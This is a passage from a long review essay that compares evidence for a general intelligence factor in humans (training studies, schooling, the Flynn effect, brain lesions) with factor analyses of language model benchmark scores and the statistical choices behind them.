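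This answer is convincing for working memory, where there are many samples, but much less so for chess, where three samples couldn't rule out a modest benefit. *Can we enhance working memory?* also found more variation between studies than chance would explain, so some programmes may work slightly better than others.

These trials are hard to use for studying the common cause of intelligence because they test how practising memory tasks affects reasoning, and that practice may not improve working memory much. Participants may have learned tricks that help only with n-back. *Examining Working Memory Training for Healthy Adults*, which combines six meta-analyses, found only a small improvement in working memory. In *Can we enhance working memory?*, the programmes that raised working memory more did not raise fluid intelligence significantly more, but the estimate is too imprecise to exclude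 a moderate link.

### What a year of school does

Schooling lasts far longer than any brain-training programme, and it does raise IQ scores. It is hard to say by how much, because clever children tend to stay in school longer. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined 42 data sets with more than 600,000 participants, using only studies that had tried to separate the two effects. The studies did so in three ways:

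- Some compared people with the same early test score who later had different amounts of education. Each extra year went with 1.2 IQ points.
- Some used changes in the law. Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine at different times in different places, which let researchers compare otherwise similar young men at military call-up. Across studies of this kind, a year was worth 2.1 points.
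- Some compared children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school, who are almost the same age but a year apart in schooling. A year was worth 5.2 points.

The 1.2 figure is the least certain. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability* questions whether higher education has any effect. If the early test measures ability imperfectly, two people with the same early score may differ in ability, and the abler one is more likely to go to university. The effect attributed to education then includes a difference that already existed. The 5.2 figure comes from a stronger design, but Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study of this type that followed the children into adulthood to see whether the gain lasted.

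The gains from schooling are broad. In studies of school starting dates, a year of school added 5.1 points on fluid tests and 5.4 on crystallized ones. Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022), in *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, found that schooling raised working memory, fluid and crystallized scores in 6,567 children aged 9 to 11.

Broad gains from school are weaker evidence of transfer than broad gains from n-back would have been, because school trains children in many things at once. In the starting-date studies, scores rose by 6.2 points a year on tests of subjects that schools teach directly, such as reading and arithmetic, and by 3.8 on other tests. But schools rarely teach pupils to complete abstract patterns, so the 3.8-point gain must mean that some of what children learn, perhaps concentration or a habit of abstract reasoning, is useful outside the lessons.

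Ritchie and Tucker-Drob could not tell whether schooling raised g, because most of their studies reported separate tests. The best evidence on this comes from an earlier study by Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015). *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* used data on 1,091 people born in 1936, who took ten varied tests at about age 70. Most had also taken an intelligence test at age 11. The study compared three models of how education might have affected the later scores. In the first, education raised g, which raised all the scores. In the second, it raised g and a few particular skills, and in the third, it raised only particular skills.

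All three models fitted the data well, but the third fitted best. It linked education to seven of the ten tests, most strongly to remembering a story, where an extra standard deviation of education went with a gain of 0.15 standard deviations. The model fitted without a link to the other three tests, which all required people to hold a sequence in mind, although a rise in g should have improved those scores too.

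The participants had chosen or been born into different amounts of schooling, so this is not an experiment. If the test at 11 had underestimated some children's ability, those children should have scored better on every test at 70, in proportion to each test's loading on g. That would have favoured the models with a link from education to g, so this common concern about such studies makes the opposite result more convincing. The result also fits Spearman's view that education mostly affects specific abilities.

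### Scores that rise from one generation to the next

The Flynn effect is much larger than any change a training programme has produced. Average scores rose by about two to four points a decade from the early twentieth century, according to *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g*, and about twice as fast on fluid tests as on crystallized ones. Genes cannot have changed enough to explain this. But nutrition, medicine and schooling all improved during the same period, and there is no control group to separate their effects.

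If the environment had raised g, scores should have risen most on the tests with the highest g loadings. Earlier studies disagreed on whether they did. Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026), in *To g or Not to g?*, analysed 1,187 children in Louisville, Kentucky, who took three successive versions of the Wechsler children's scale between 1957 and 1999. Scores on tests that use pictures and blocks rose by more than their loadings implied, and scores on verbal tests rose by less.

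The pattern is uncertain, however. When Giangrande and colleagues estimated the gains by comparing old and new versions of the test, picture-and-block scores rose more than verbal ones. When they compared children by date of birth, verbal scores rose slightly more. Their results fit poorly with a simple rise in g, but they don't show clearly which skills rose instead.

Other researchers look at whether the correlations between tests change. In Austria, scores rose between 2005 and 2018 while the correlations weakened. This is limited evidence that specific skills had grown and g had not, because correlations depend on how people differ from one another and reveal little about the average. If every Austrian gained exactly ten points on vocabulary, the correlations would stay the same. Giangrande and colleagues make a similar objection to this method.

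In several countries, scores have recently stopped rising or begun to fall, which gives researchers another chance to see whether all the abilities change together.

### Injuries that damage reasoning and injuries that spare it

Brain scans show that a network of regions in the frontal and parietal lobes becomes active during many kinds of difficult task. John Duncan, who ran the experiment with two streams of letters, calls it the multiple-demand system and thinks it supports problem solving in general. Scans can't show that reasoning depends on the network, but studies of people with brain injuries can provide stronger evidence.

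Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues, in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, studied 80 people with lasting damage to a limited part of the brain. They used age and a reading test to estimate how well each person would have done on reasoning puzzles before the injury, and compared this with the person's current score. They then used scans of healthy people to work out how much of each patient's damage fell in the multiple-demand system and how much in the areas that process language.

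People with more damage to the multiple-demand system had lost more fluid intelligence (r = −0.30), while damage to the language areas made no detectable difference (r = 0.04). The pattern was reversed for verbal fluency, measured by having patients list words beginning with a given letter. Psychologists call this a double dissociation, and it is hard to explain if a single capacity underlies both abilities.

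It isn't very surprising that damage to the reasoning network didn't predict verbal fluency, because Woolgar and colleagues had first removed the part of each fluency score that fluid intelligence could predict. The finding that language damage doesn't impair reasoning doesn't have this problem. A correlation of 0.30 is also modest, since it accounts for only 9% of the variation between patients.

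Other patients have lost most of one ability and kept others. Woolgar and colleagues cite people with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their language but can still do many kinds of complex thinking. After a brain operation in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no lasting new memories, but his IQ remained at least average.

The aphasia cases are also relevant to the suggestion that chimpanzees might differ from us mainly by lacking language. Adults can evidently reason without much language. But these patients had used language for decades before their injuries, and it might still be necessary for developing the ability to reason.

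The evidence for a general reasoning network has held up in larger groups, although researchers disagree about its location. *Distributed neural system for general intelligence revealed by lesion mapping* (2010) measured g from several tests in 241 patients. Low g was associated with damage to a limited set of frontal and parietal areas and the connections between them. *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* compared 227 patients with 165 healthy people on a hard version of Raven's matrices. Only patients with frontal damage did worse, especially if the damage was on the right side, and the parietal lobe contributed little.

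Losing fluid intelligence also explains some problems that look more specific. Patients with frontal damage often do badly on the Wisconsin Card Sorting test, in which people have to work out a rule for sorting cards and notice when it changes. Roca, Parr and colleagues, in *Executive function and fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions*, found that the patients' loss of fluid intelligence entirely accounted for their poor performance. But Smith, Pinasco and colleagues (2022), in *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions*, note that loss of fluid intelligence predicts problems on several classic laboratory tests but not on a task closer to everyday life.

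The best human evidence for something like a common cause is that damage to a limited part of the brain lowers performance on many kinds of problem. This rules out a version of the bundle view in which abilities share nothing. It does not show that the damaged network contains a single capacity, because the separate executive processes proposed by process overlap theory could lie close together there, and an injury would often damage more than one of them.

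Even if damage to a network impairs many abilities, this doesn't show that strengthening the network would improve them all. Those abilities may depend on a working network without benefiting from extra capacity.

### Why failed training leaves a fixed capacity possible

The training trials are strong evidence that people do not have a common capacity they can raise by practising a demanding task for a few weeks. But a common capacity that practice does not change, such as the mental speed Jensen had in mind, would produce the same results. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* similarly treats fluid intelligence as a stable property of a person.

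A defender of g who says that practice can't change the common capacity must concede that whatever people gain by practising comes from particular skills. The unitary view would then explain why some people learn more easily than others, but the bundle view would be roughly right about what happens when they learn.

The distinction matters for AI because developers can enlarge a neural network, change its design or the way it learns, and retrain it from the beginning, which nobody can do to an adult brain. If a common capacity depends on properties like size, design and learning method, it may be nearly fixed in people but easy to raise in machines. On Yudkowsky's reading, the change from chimpanzee to human brains was of this kind, and it took far too many generations for any training study to reproduce.

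Failed brain training is therefore poor evidence that improvements in AI will stay narrow. It is more relevant when a developer trains an existing model further on one skill, since that resembles giving an adult 20 sessions of n-back. Even then the comparison is loose, because a model might practise for the equivalent of many human lifetimes, while the longest course in Jaeggi's experiment lasted 19 days.

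## Evidence of a general factor in language model benchmark scores

Developers have built thousands of language models, and researchers can compare the models' benchmark scores using the same statistics Spearman applied to schoolchildren's test scores, with each model treated as a person and each benchmark as a test.

### Models as test-takers

Because anyone can download an open model, adjust it slightly and publish it under a new name, a long list of models may contain hundreds of near-copies, which add little information. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, began with 3,862 models listed on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They removed near-duplicates with a clustering program, then dropped models of the same size with similar names, which left 591. Results were similar with a looser filter that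 kept 2,415 models, so near-copies probably didn't create the pattern. Smaller studies can't discard so many models. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, had only 29, and 21 of them came from OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs.

Developers also choose each model's training data. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) compared 60 models and found that the T0 family came close behind Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on a group of reading and summarizing tasks. T0's developers had trained it on several of the datasets in that group.

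Models also arrive in sequence, and differences in age can make their scores correlate, as Epoch AI warned about its own data.

Language models don't get tired, so researchers can ask them thousands of questions and get more precise scores than they could from people.

### What four studies found

The most recent of the four main studies, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026), takes its scores for 156 models from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models.

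| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Factors | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 3 | 82% for all three |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 1 general, 1 narrower | 66% for the general factor |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | 8 | at least 85% for all eight |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 1 | 75% |

All of Ilić and Gignac's correlations were positive, with an average of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. Some of the gap arises because the human scores contain more random error, which weakens correlations. The observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the tests' reliability, which is 1 for a test with no random error. The models' tests had a median reliability of 0.97, while Ilić and Gignac suggest 0.75 to 0.80 for the parts of a human IQ test. Correcting for this would raise the human average to about 0.6 and the models'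 average to 0.75.

The models also took only written tests, which probably resemble one another more than the tests in a full human battery do. But the verbal parts of the Wechsler scales correlate with one another at only 0.55 to 0.60 in people, so this similarity doesn't seem to explain the whole gap either.

Ilić and Gignac had expected four separate abilities: reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. A model with those four factors did not produce a usable solution, and a model with one factor fitted poorly, scoring 0.81 on an index where they wanted at least 0.95. They got an acceptable fit by combining a general factor with a narrower one for reading and knowledge, and by allowing three pairs of tests to correlate beyond what the factors explained. They added one of those correlations only after seeing where the model fitted poorly, so the final structure needs checking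 on new data. The general factor is probably more reliable than the rest of the structure, since it accounted for 66% of the variance even with the other terms included. An earlier draft of the paper reported 85%.

They named it "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement. Gignac had argued elsewhere that the evidence for achievement is stronger, because an intelligence test requires novel problems and nobody can be sure a model hasn't practised similar ones. This is close to Chollet's distinction between having a skill and being able to acquire one.

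Burnell and colleagues concluded that the abilities of language models are "not monolithic". They identified three factors: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (predicting the next piece of text). The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, but some correlations were close to zero or negative. For example, scores on law school admission questions correlated at −0.25 with scores on judging whether film reviews were positive.

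Instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow instructions, scored higher on reasoning (r = 0.44) and lower on language modelling (r = −0.50). This suggests that one change can improve some abilities while harming others, but the evidence comes from comparing different models, and a few small instruction-tuned models had extremely low language-modelling scores.

The three-factor solution also fitted poorly, as Burnell and colleagues had expected with 29 models. It scored only 0.61 on the index where Ilić and Gignac wanted 0.95. A second, Bayesian method, which works better with small samples, also found three factors.

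### Why the studies disagree about the number of factors

Part of the disagreement is about how to describe the same correlations. After extracting factors, researchers often rotate them, choosing new axes to make each factor easier to name. Suppose four tests each load 0.7 on a general factor, and a second factor splits them into pairs, with loadings of 0.4 for one pair and −0.4 for the other. The general factor then accounts for 49% of the variance and the second for 16%.

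Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives one factor with loadings of 0.78 on the first pair and 0.21 on the second, and another with the reverse. Each accounts for 32.5% of the variance, and neither looks general. The original and rotated factors imply the same correlations, 0.65 within each pair and 0.33 across pairs, so test scores cannot show which description is right.

Burnell and colleagues and Maimon and colleagues both rotated their factors. The largest of Burnell and colleagues' three factors accounts for 33% of the variance, but with 27 tasks and an average correlation of 0.56, the variance-share formula gives the first principal component at least 58%. The three factors also correlate with one another, at 0.22, 0.43 and 0.51, so there could be a general factor above them, as in Carroll's hierarchy. Maimon and colleagues' rotation keeps the factors uncorrelated and favours loadings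 that are either large or close to zero, so it tends to split up a general factor.

Researchers also have to decide how many factors to keep. Maimon and colleagues used Kaiser's rule, which keeps components whose eigenvalue, the variance they account for, is greater than 1. A single standardized test has a variance of 1, so a component that accounts for less than that does not summarise anything.

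Chance alone produces eigenvalues above 1, the cutoff in Kaiser's rule. If 60 models had unrelated scores on 44 benchmarks, about 18 of the 44 components would pass, and the largest eigenvalue would be a little above 3. Fewer components would pass by chance on real benchmarks, because a strong first component accounts for much of the variance, but some of the later factors could still be noise.

Maimon and colleagues also required the factors together to account for 85% of the variance. Haznitrama and colleagues would have needed at least two factors to reach that threshold, because their single factor accounts for 75%.

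Parallel analysis accounts for chance more directly. A researcher generates random scores for the same number of models and benchmarks, finds their eigenvalues, and keeps only the components of the real data whose eigenvalues are larger. Haznitrama and colleagues found one dimension with this method, as did Ilić and Gignac.

However, parallel analysis can miss a second ability when the first component is very strong. In Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests, the first component accounts for at least 9 of the 12 units of total variance, leaving at most 3 for the other 11 components. The second component in random data of the same size has an eigenvalue of about 1.2, so a second ability would need about 40% of the remaining variance to be counted. Haznitrama and colleagues' second factor would have needed more than half. A missed second ability may be why Ilić and Gignac's one-factor model fitted poorly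 even though parallel analysis indicated one factor. They note that parallel analysis gives the wrong number of factors in about a quarter of cases.

Maimon and colleagues tested their choice of eight factors. When they kept six or seven, distinct skills merged or disappeared, and when they kept nine or ten, the extra factors were redundant. When they removed a random 30% of the models, the factors rotated by less than 14 degrees, where 90 degrees would mean no resemblance. This is reasonable evidence that the eight factors are not just noise, although Maimon and colleagues do not claim that eight is the only correct number. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) fitted models with every number of skills from 1 to 12 and illustrated its results with the four-skill model.

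### How the choice of benchmarks changes the result

Ilić and Gignac published the correlations between all 12 tests, so readers can calculate how a different selection would have changed the result. The seven tests without mathematics correlate with one another at 0.91 on average, and the five mathematics tests at 0.64. For the same models, the first component would account for at least 93% of the variance using only the seven tests without mathematics, and at least 71% using only the mathematics tests.

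The lowest correlation, 0.35, is between two sets of questions from the same elementary mathematics benchmark. The mathematics tests correlate with one another at 0.64, the same as with the other tests. This counts against a separate mathematical ability in these models, but several of the mathematics tests had only 30 to 50 questions.

Adding an unusual test can weaken the evidence for a general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models tests adapted from ones psychologists use, including a picture version of Raven's matrices. The models' average scores across all the tests correlated at 0.86 with their averages on standard benchmarks, but their scores on the picture puzzles alone correlated at only 0.09. With ten models, the true correlation for the puzzles could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so this result is a reason to include more such tests rather than proof of a separate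 ability.

It is also unclear whether the extra factors are the kind of abilities the bundle view needs. One of Maimon and colleagues' eight factors includes both medical and legal questions. Another combines mathematics with writing faithful summaries, perhaps because small errors ruin both. Easy tests tend to group together regardless of subject, and most factors contain mainly multiple-choice tasks or mainly writing tasks. Some of the factors may therefore reflect the difficulty and format of the tests more than separate kinds of knowledge that developers would have to build one by one.

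The eight factors help with prediction. Maimon and colleagues could test a new model on 12 benchmarks and estimate its scores on all 44 fairly accurately. But when they fitted the factors to 48 earlier models and tried to predict the scores of 12 newer ones, the average squared error was three to four times as large, at 0.32 to 0.42 instead of 0.10. The larger errors suggest that the structure of skills had at least partly changed, although Maimon and colleagues argue that newer models improve within the same structure.

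A single ranking of models did well in another comparison by Maimon and colleagues. For 13 models, they checked benchmark results against ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. The average of the eight skill scores correlated with the ratings at 0.73, while a plain average of the benchmark scores correlated at about 0.86. Maimon and colleagues object that a few benchmarks account for most of the higher correlation, and that two models with nearly identical ratings had very different skill profiles.

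### How the Epoch Capabilities Index puts models on one scale

Ordinary factor analysis needs scores for nearly every model on nearly every test. That is impractical over many years, because old models score close to zero on new benchmarks and new models score close to 100% on old ones. To avoid this problem, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method behind Epoch AI's index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*. The method gives each model one number for capability and each benchmark two, a difficulty and a slope.

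A model far below a benchmark's difficulty scores no better than guessing, and a model far above it scores close to 100%. Between those extremes, the expected score follows an S-shaped curve, and the slope determines how quickly it rises. For a benchmark where guessing earns nothing, a standard curve of this kind is

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's capability, b is the benchmark's difficulty and a is its slope.

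Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and Model A scores 88% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. On this curve, those scores put Model A 2 units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 1 unit below the hard one's, so the hard benchmark is 3 units harder. Model B has been tested only on the hard benchmark, and its score of 73% puts it 1 unit above that benchmark's difficulty. Model B is therefore 2 units more capable than Model A, and its expected score on the easy benchmark is 98%.

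No set of values reproduces real scores exactly, so a program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that come closest to reproducing all the known scores at once. Ho and colleagues combined scores from around 40 benchmarks and 200 models in this way. According to Epoch AI's documentation, the index now includes 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI also publishes separate versions for mathematics and software engineering.

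The method assumes that each model has a single capability, an assumption Ho and colleagues call "over-simplified", so the resulting index is not evidence that models have only one ability. Developers can also improve a model's scores on particular benchmarks without making it better in general.

Ho and colleagues suggest that the index could provide an early warning of an intelligence explosion. In simulated data, they could reliably detect a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months. The simulated progress changed pace once and suddenly, while a real acceleration might be more gradual. A faster rise in the index also wouldn't show whether the gains were broad, since an AI that improved only at mathematics and coding would still raise it. Comparing the separate versions for mathematics and coding would help, but an automated AI researcher would probably improve at those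 subjects first. Showing that gains had spread would require similar scales for subjects such as law and medicine.

### How strongly benchmarks agree in Epoch AI's data

Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. It compared models' rankings because scores flatten out near 100%, which would distort an ordinary correlation. It sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, although one passage in its write-up swaps these figures. The small gap favours a single ranking of models across categories, because the correlations between categories should be much lower if mathematics and coding were unrelated abilities.

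But some of these correlations may be based on as few as five models. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would have a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. The median over many pairs is more reliable than any single pair, but the pairs share many of the same models, so their errors don't fully cancel.

The index has a median rank correlation of 0.90 with the benchmarks, ranging from 0.46 to 0.96. Every benchmark is also part of the index, so these correlations are higher than they would be for benchmarks left out of it. Even so, the index predicts models' ranking on at least one benchmark rather poorly.

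## Tests of what the language model factor reflects

Epoch AI describes two explanations for why language models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others. In the "deep" world, developers raise a single ability, while in the "contingent" world they raise many unrelated ones.

We can't determine from the scores alone which explanation is right. Suppose each model's score on each of twelve benchmarks is the sum of a shared part, with a variance of 3, and a part specific to that benchmark, with a variance of 1. Any two benchmarks then correlate at 3/4, and by the variance-share formula the first component accounts for 77% of the variance. The table of scores would be the same whether the shared part is the model's ability, as in the deep world, or the amount of money the developer divided evenly among twelve separate projects, as in the contingent world.

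If a developer stopped paying for progress in law, its models' law scores would stall in the contingent world but keep rising with their other scores in the deep world. Outsiders can't see what companies spend on each skill, so researchers have had to rely on a model's size, release date, developer and other visible information.

### Removing the effect of model size

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied how 4,395 open models from a public Hugging Face leaderboard scored on 19 short tests, which include detecting sarcasm, keeping track of shuffled objects and working out what shape a piece of code would draw. The correlations between tests averaged 0.64. They ranged from 0.11, between questions about sports and puzzles about who is lying, to 0.93, between two tests that involve looking up items in a list.

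Kearns then fitted a curve to predict each test score from the model's number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the network. When he correlated the parts of the scores that the curves didn't explain, the average correlation fell to 0.48.

If size accounts for a share s of the variance in each of two tests, removing its effect changes their correlation from r to (r − s)/(1 − s). The fall from 0.64 to 0.48 corresponds to an s of about 0.31. This is consistent with the curves, which accounted for between 12% and 52% of the variance, depending on the test. The correlations would disappear only if size accounted for about 64% of the variance in every test.

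Even among models of equal size, those that are better at one test tend to be better at the others. Some of this may be due to the amount and quality of the training data, which the number of parameters doesn't measure. Some may also come from near-copies, which would be about the same size and good at the same things. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Cartography* that many entries on this leaderboard are variants of a few base models.

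Kearns concludes that the general factor is "illusory" and is a proxy for scale. His main evidence is that a plain factor analysis gave one factor with 72% of the common variance, while an analysis that included the language models' size gave three main factors with 41%, 36% and 14%. But the second analysis also used transformed scores, which stretched out the differences between scores near 100% and between scores near the guessing rate. When he used the transformed scores without including size, the factors had 41%, 37% and 14%. The transformation therefore broke up the general factor, and including size made almost no difference.

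Hardy and colleagues used the same leaderboard but concluded that larger models were better mostly at what the benchmarks had in common. They analysed answers to individual questions from six benchmarks, and their preferred statistical model had a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. A tenfold increase in parameters raised the general factor by 1.05 units, a very steady effect with a reliability of 0.97 out of 1. Size had little effect on the separate factors, except the one for a test of broad knowledge.

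Even if network size explained every correlation, the deep explanation could still be true, because enlarging a network might raise one underlying ability or many unrelated abilities at once.

### Removing the effect of release date

Companies rarely publish the sizes of their leading models now, so *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used release dates instead. Its data came from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on 6 July 2026 and covered twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work. The data included 421 configurations, and one model could appear several times with different settings for how long it reasons. The main results use only the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

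The twelve benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.79, and the first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance. For twelve tests with that average correlation, the variance-share formula gives a minimum of (1 + 11 × 0.79)/12, or 80.8%. The reported share can fall slightly below this because Zhu's average uses rankings and the component uses the scores themselves. The 79.4% therefore adds almost no information beyond the average correlation.

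Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the leading factor (R² = 0.505). Zhu then removed the time trend from each benchmark and repeated the analysis. If only one factor is extracted, it automatically accounts for 100% of the common variance, so Zhu extracted three and measured the largest one's share. Removing the trend reduced that share from 74.5% to 59.6%.

Zhu predicted a drop of at least 15 points before seeing the data, and reported that the prediction failed. Zhu also acknowledges that the threshold came from misreading the 72% and 41% in Kearns's thesis. The estimate is too uncertain for a miss of a tenth of a point to matter, since the 95% interval runs from an increase of 5.3 points to a drop of 32.7. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the drop was 24.1 points.

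A general factor remained after the adjustment, and parallel analysis still found one factor. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports a similar result for 19 models and five benchmarks. Removing the time trend reduced the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive. Comparing old models with new ones therefore inflates the general factor but doesn't create it.

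Adjusting for date, like adjusting for size, can't distinguish the deep world from the contingent one, because over time the underlying ability rises in the deep world and budgets rise in the contingent one. As Zhu notes, newer models have better data and training methods, so the adjustment also removes real progress.

### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer argues that the general factor was strongest in 2023 and early 2024, when every company was building larger versions of much the same model, and that it has weakened as companies specialise. He grouped models into four periods and used four benchmarks covering general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and programming.

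| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last period begins with the arrival of reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, which work through many intermediate steps before answering. If the fall is real, it supports the contingent explanation, because it suggests that a company can choose to work on some abilities and neglect others.

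Four models are far too few to show this. Krakauer shuffled the scores of seven models to destroy any real relationship between the four benchmarks, and the first component still explained at least 64% of the variance in one out of twenty shuffles. This would happen by chance more often with four models, so the 64% in the last period is consistent with either no general factor or a strong one that the small sample happened to miss. Krakauer acknowledges that he can't test the last period.

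The fall from 92% to 80% is weak evidence because it compares a result from eight models with one from seven. For a single pair of benchmarks, the difference between a correlation of 0.90 among eight models and 0.73 among seven is smaller than its standard error.

Even a real fall in the first component's share might only reflect models approaching perfect scores on old benchmarks. As scores near the maximum, the differences between models shrink until they are mostly luck, and luck on one test doesn't correlate with luck on another. Krakauer discusses this problem and estimates that scores on his general knowledge benchmark will level off at about 94%. In Zhu's data from July 2026, which include reasoning models and harder benchmarks, the first component's share is back up to 79%.

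After removing the first component, Krakauer found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He concluded that models trade off ability in one area against ability in another, such as knowledge against programming.

This conclusion doesn't follow, because the calculation produces negative correlations by itself. His first component gives nearly equal weight to all five benchmarks, so removing it is almost the same as subtracting each model's average score. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above its own average on programming must be below it on something else, even if it beats every other model on all five benchmarks. When the five benchmarks have similar amounts of variance left over, this forces an average correlation of −1/4, and Krakauer's was −0.24. The pairs that stayed positive are more interesting.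 Competition mathematics correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school mathematics with programming (0.53), though this is based on only 19 models.

### Differences between developers

If a company can choose what its models are good at, models from the same company should have similar strengths. Epoch AI found some evidence of this in the second component of its benchmark data.

The component has positive weights on benchmarks in which a model must act over many steps, such as doing office work in a simulated company (0.42), operating a computer (0.37 and 0.35) and playing the factory-building game Factorio (0.33). It has negative weights on understanding videos (−0.35), predicting simple physics from pictures (−0.28) and the hardest tier of a research mathematics benchmark (−0.26). The five models that score highest on this component, which Epoch AI calls "Claudiness", are all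 versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that score lowest are all from OpenAI.

The second component shows only that Claude models were better at agentic tasks, and worse at mathematics and vision, than one would expect from their overall level. Its negative weights don't mean that training a model to act as an agent makes it worse at mathematics. The component must have weights of both signs because it has to be unrelated to the first, whose largest weights are all positive.

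The component was only borderline, and many scores were missing. Epoch AI filled each gap using the scores of the five most similar models, which makes similar models look even more alike and may have strengthened the pattern. But the calculation did not use information about who made each model, and it still put one company's models at the top and another's at the bottom. The result also matches Anthropic's emphasis on coding agents.

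The write-up treats this as only slight evidence for the contingent world, which seems right. Anthropic's work on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics, so it may not have helped much outside that area. The named models date from 2024 and 2025, and companies' priorities may have changed since.

Hardy and colleagues provide firmer evidence. They divided up the variation in the scores of more than 4,000 open models on six benchmarks. The largest part, 43%, comes from some benchmarks being harder than others. The table shows how much of the variation three model characteristics accounted for, either by changing scores on every benchmark or by changing them differently on different benchmarks.

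| Characteristic | Same effect on every benchmark | Different effects on different benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Who contributed the model | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| The network's architecture | 4.2% | 2.9% |
| The kind of final training or adjustment | 1.9% | 4.9% |

Contributors differed more in how good their models were overall than in what their models were good at. This would be expected if they were mostly raising a general ability, or if some had more money and better data for everything. The type of final training mattered mainly for particular benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues warn against reading much into individual combinations, because many include few or no models.

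Training a model to follow instructions raised the factor specific to an instruction-following benchmark by 1.82 units and slightly lowered the general factor, by 0.22 units. Making a model larger did almost nothing for the instruction-following factor, so instruction following is at least partly a skill that developers have to train for directly. Instruction training also seemed to reduce performance on a benchmark of reasoning about long stories by 1.03 units, but the reliability of that estimate was only 0.47, compared with 0.99 for the gain in instruction following. Burnell and colleagues saw a similar mixture of gains and losses in their much smaller sample.

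### How well one number predicts other scores

Zhu tested the ranking claim directly by hiding each of the four benchmarks that imitate professional work in turn and predicting its scores from the other eleven. One method used only a model's average score on those eleven, and another used three factors.

The average alone accounted for 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, compared with 46% for information about timing and scale. Using three factors instead of the average raised the share from 77% to 81%. This reduced squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where always guessing the mean score would give an error of about 1. The three factors also predicted seven of the other eight benchmarks better.

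Those results came from linear methods, which predict a score by adding up weighted inputs. Zhu also tried methods based on decision trees, which sort models into groups using a series of yes-or-no questions. With those, the single average beat the three factors by 0.18 and 0.23 for the two methods, a larger gap than the linear methods showed. The tree methods were less accurate overall and probably had too little data to learn from, with only 96 configurations. The linear result is more believable, but the advantage of using several factors is small and depends on the method.

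Extra factors improve predictions even though parallel analysis found only one. Parallel analysis can miss a second ability when the first component is this strong. Here the second component needed 64% of the variance left over by the first to pass, and it had 37%, which could easily include a real ability.

A single score reliably separates good models from poor ones, but it is much less useful for comparing the best models, whose order depends heavily on how the score is calculated. Hardy and colleagues ranked the open models by their general factor, after allowing for size and other characteristics, and found a correlation of 0.86 with the leaderboard's ranking. But of the models in the leaderboard's top 1%, which would be about 40, only one was still in the top 1% when ranked by the general factor. About 90% stayed in the top tenth.

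### Adding people to the scale

The evidence so far comes from comparing language models with each other. A single scale works much less well for comparing models with people on the same tests. Most people score close to 100% on visual puzzles such as those in Chollet's ARC benchmark, and close to the guessing rate on graduate-level science questions. Many language models do well on the science questions and poorly on the puzzles.

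One scale can't reproduce both results. On an index like Epoch AI's, the expected score on every benchmark rises with capability, so if the science questions place a model above a person, the index predicts that the model will also beat the person at visual puzzles. Assigning the puzzles a different difficulty doesn't help, since that raises or lowers the predicted scores of both.

A statistical model from September 2026 gives each test-taker four abilities instead of one. The test-takers include AI models and nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. Each benchmark has a weight for each ability. The expected score depends on the weighted sum of the abilities minus the benchmark's difficulty, and it never falls below the guessing rate.

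The researchers named the four abilities after the benchmarks that depended on them most. One covers abstract puzzles, another scientific knowledge and reasoning, a third long tasks that a model carries out as an agent, and the fourth older question-answering tests. The fourth seems to reflect when people ran the tests more than a kind of ability, because nobody had run the benchmarks that define it most clearly on any model released after mid-2024.

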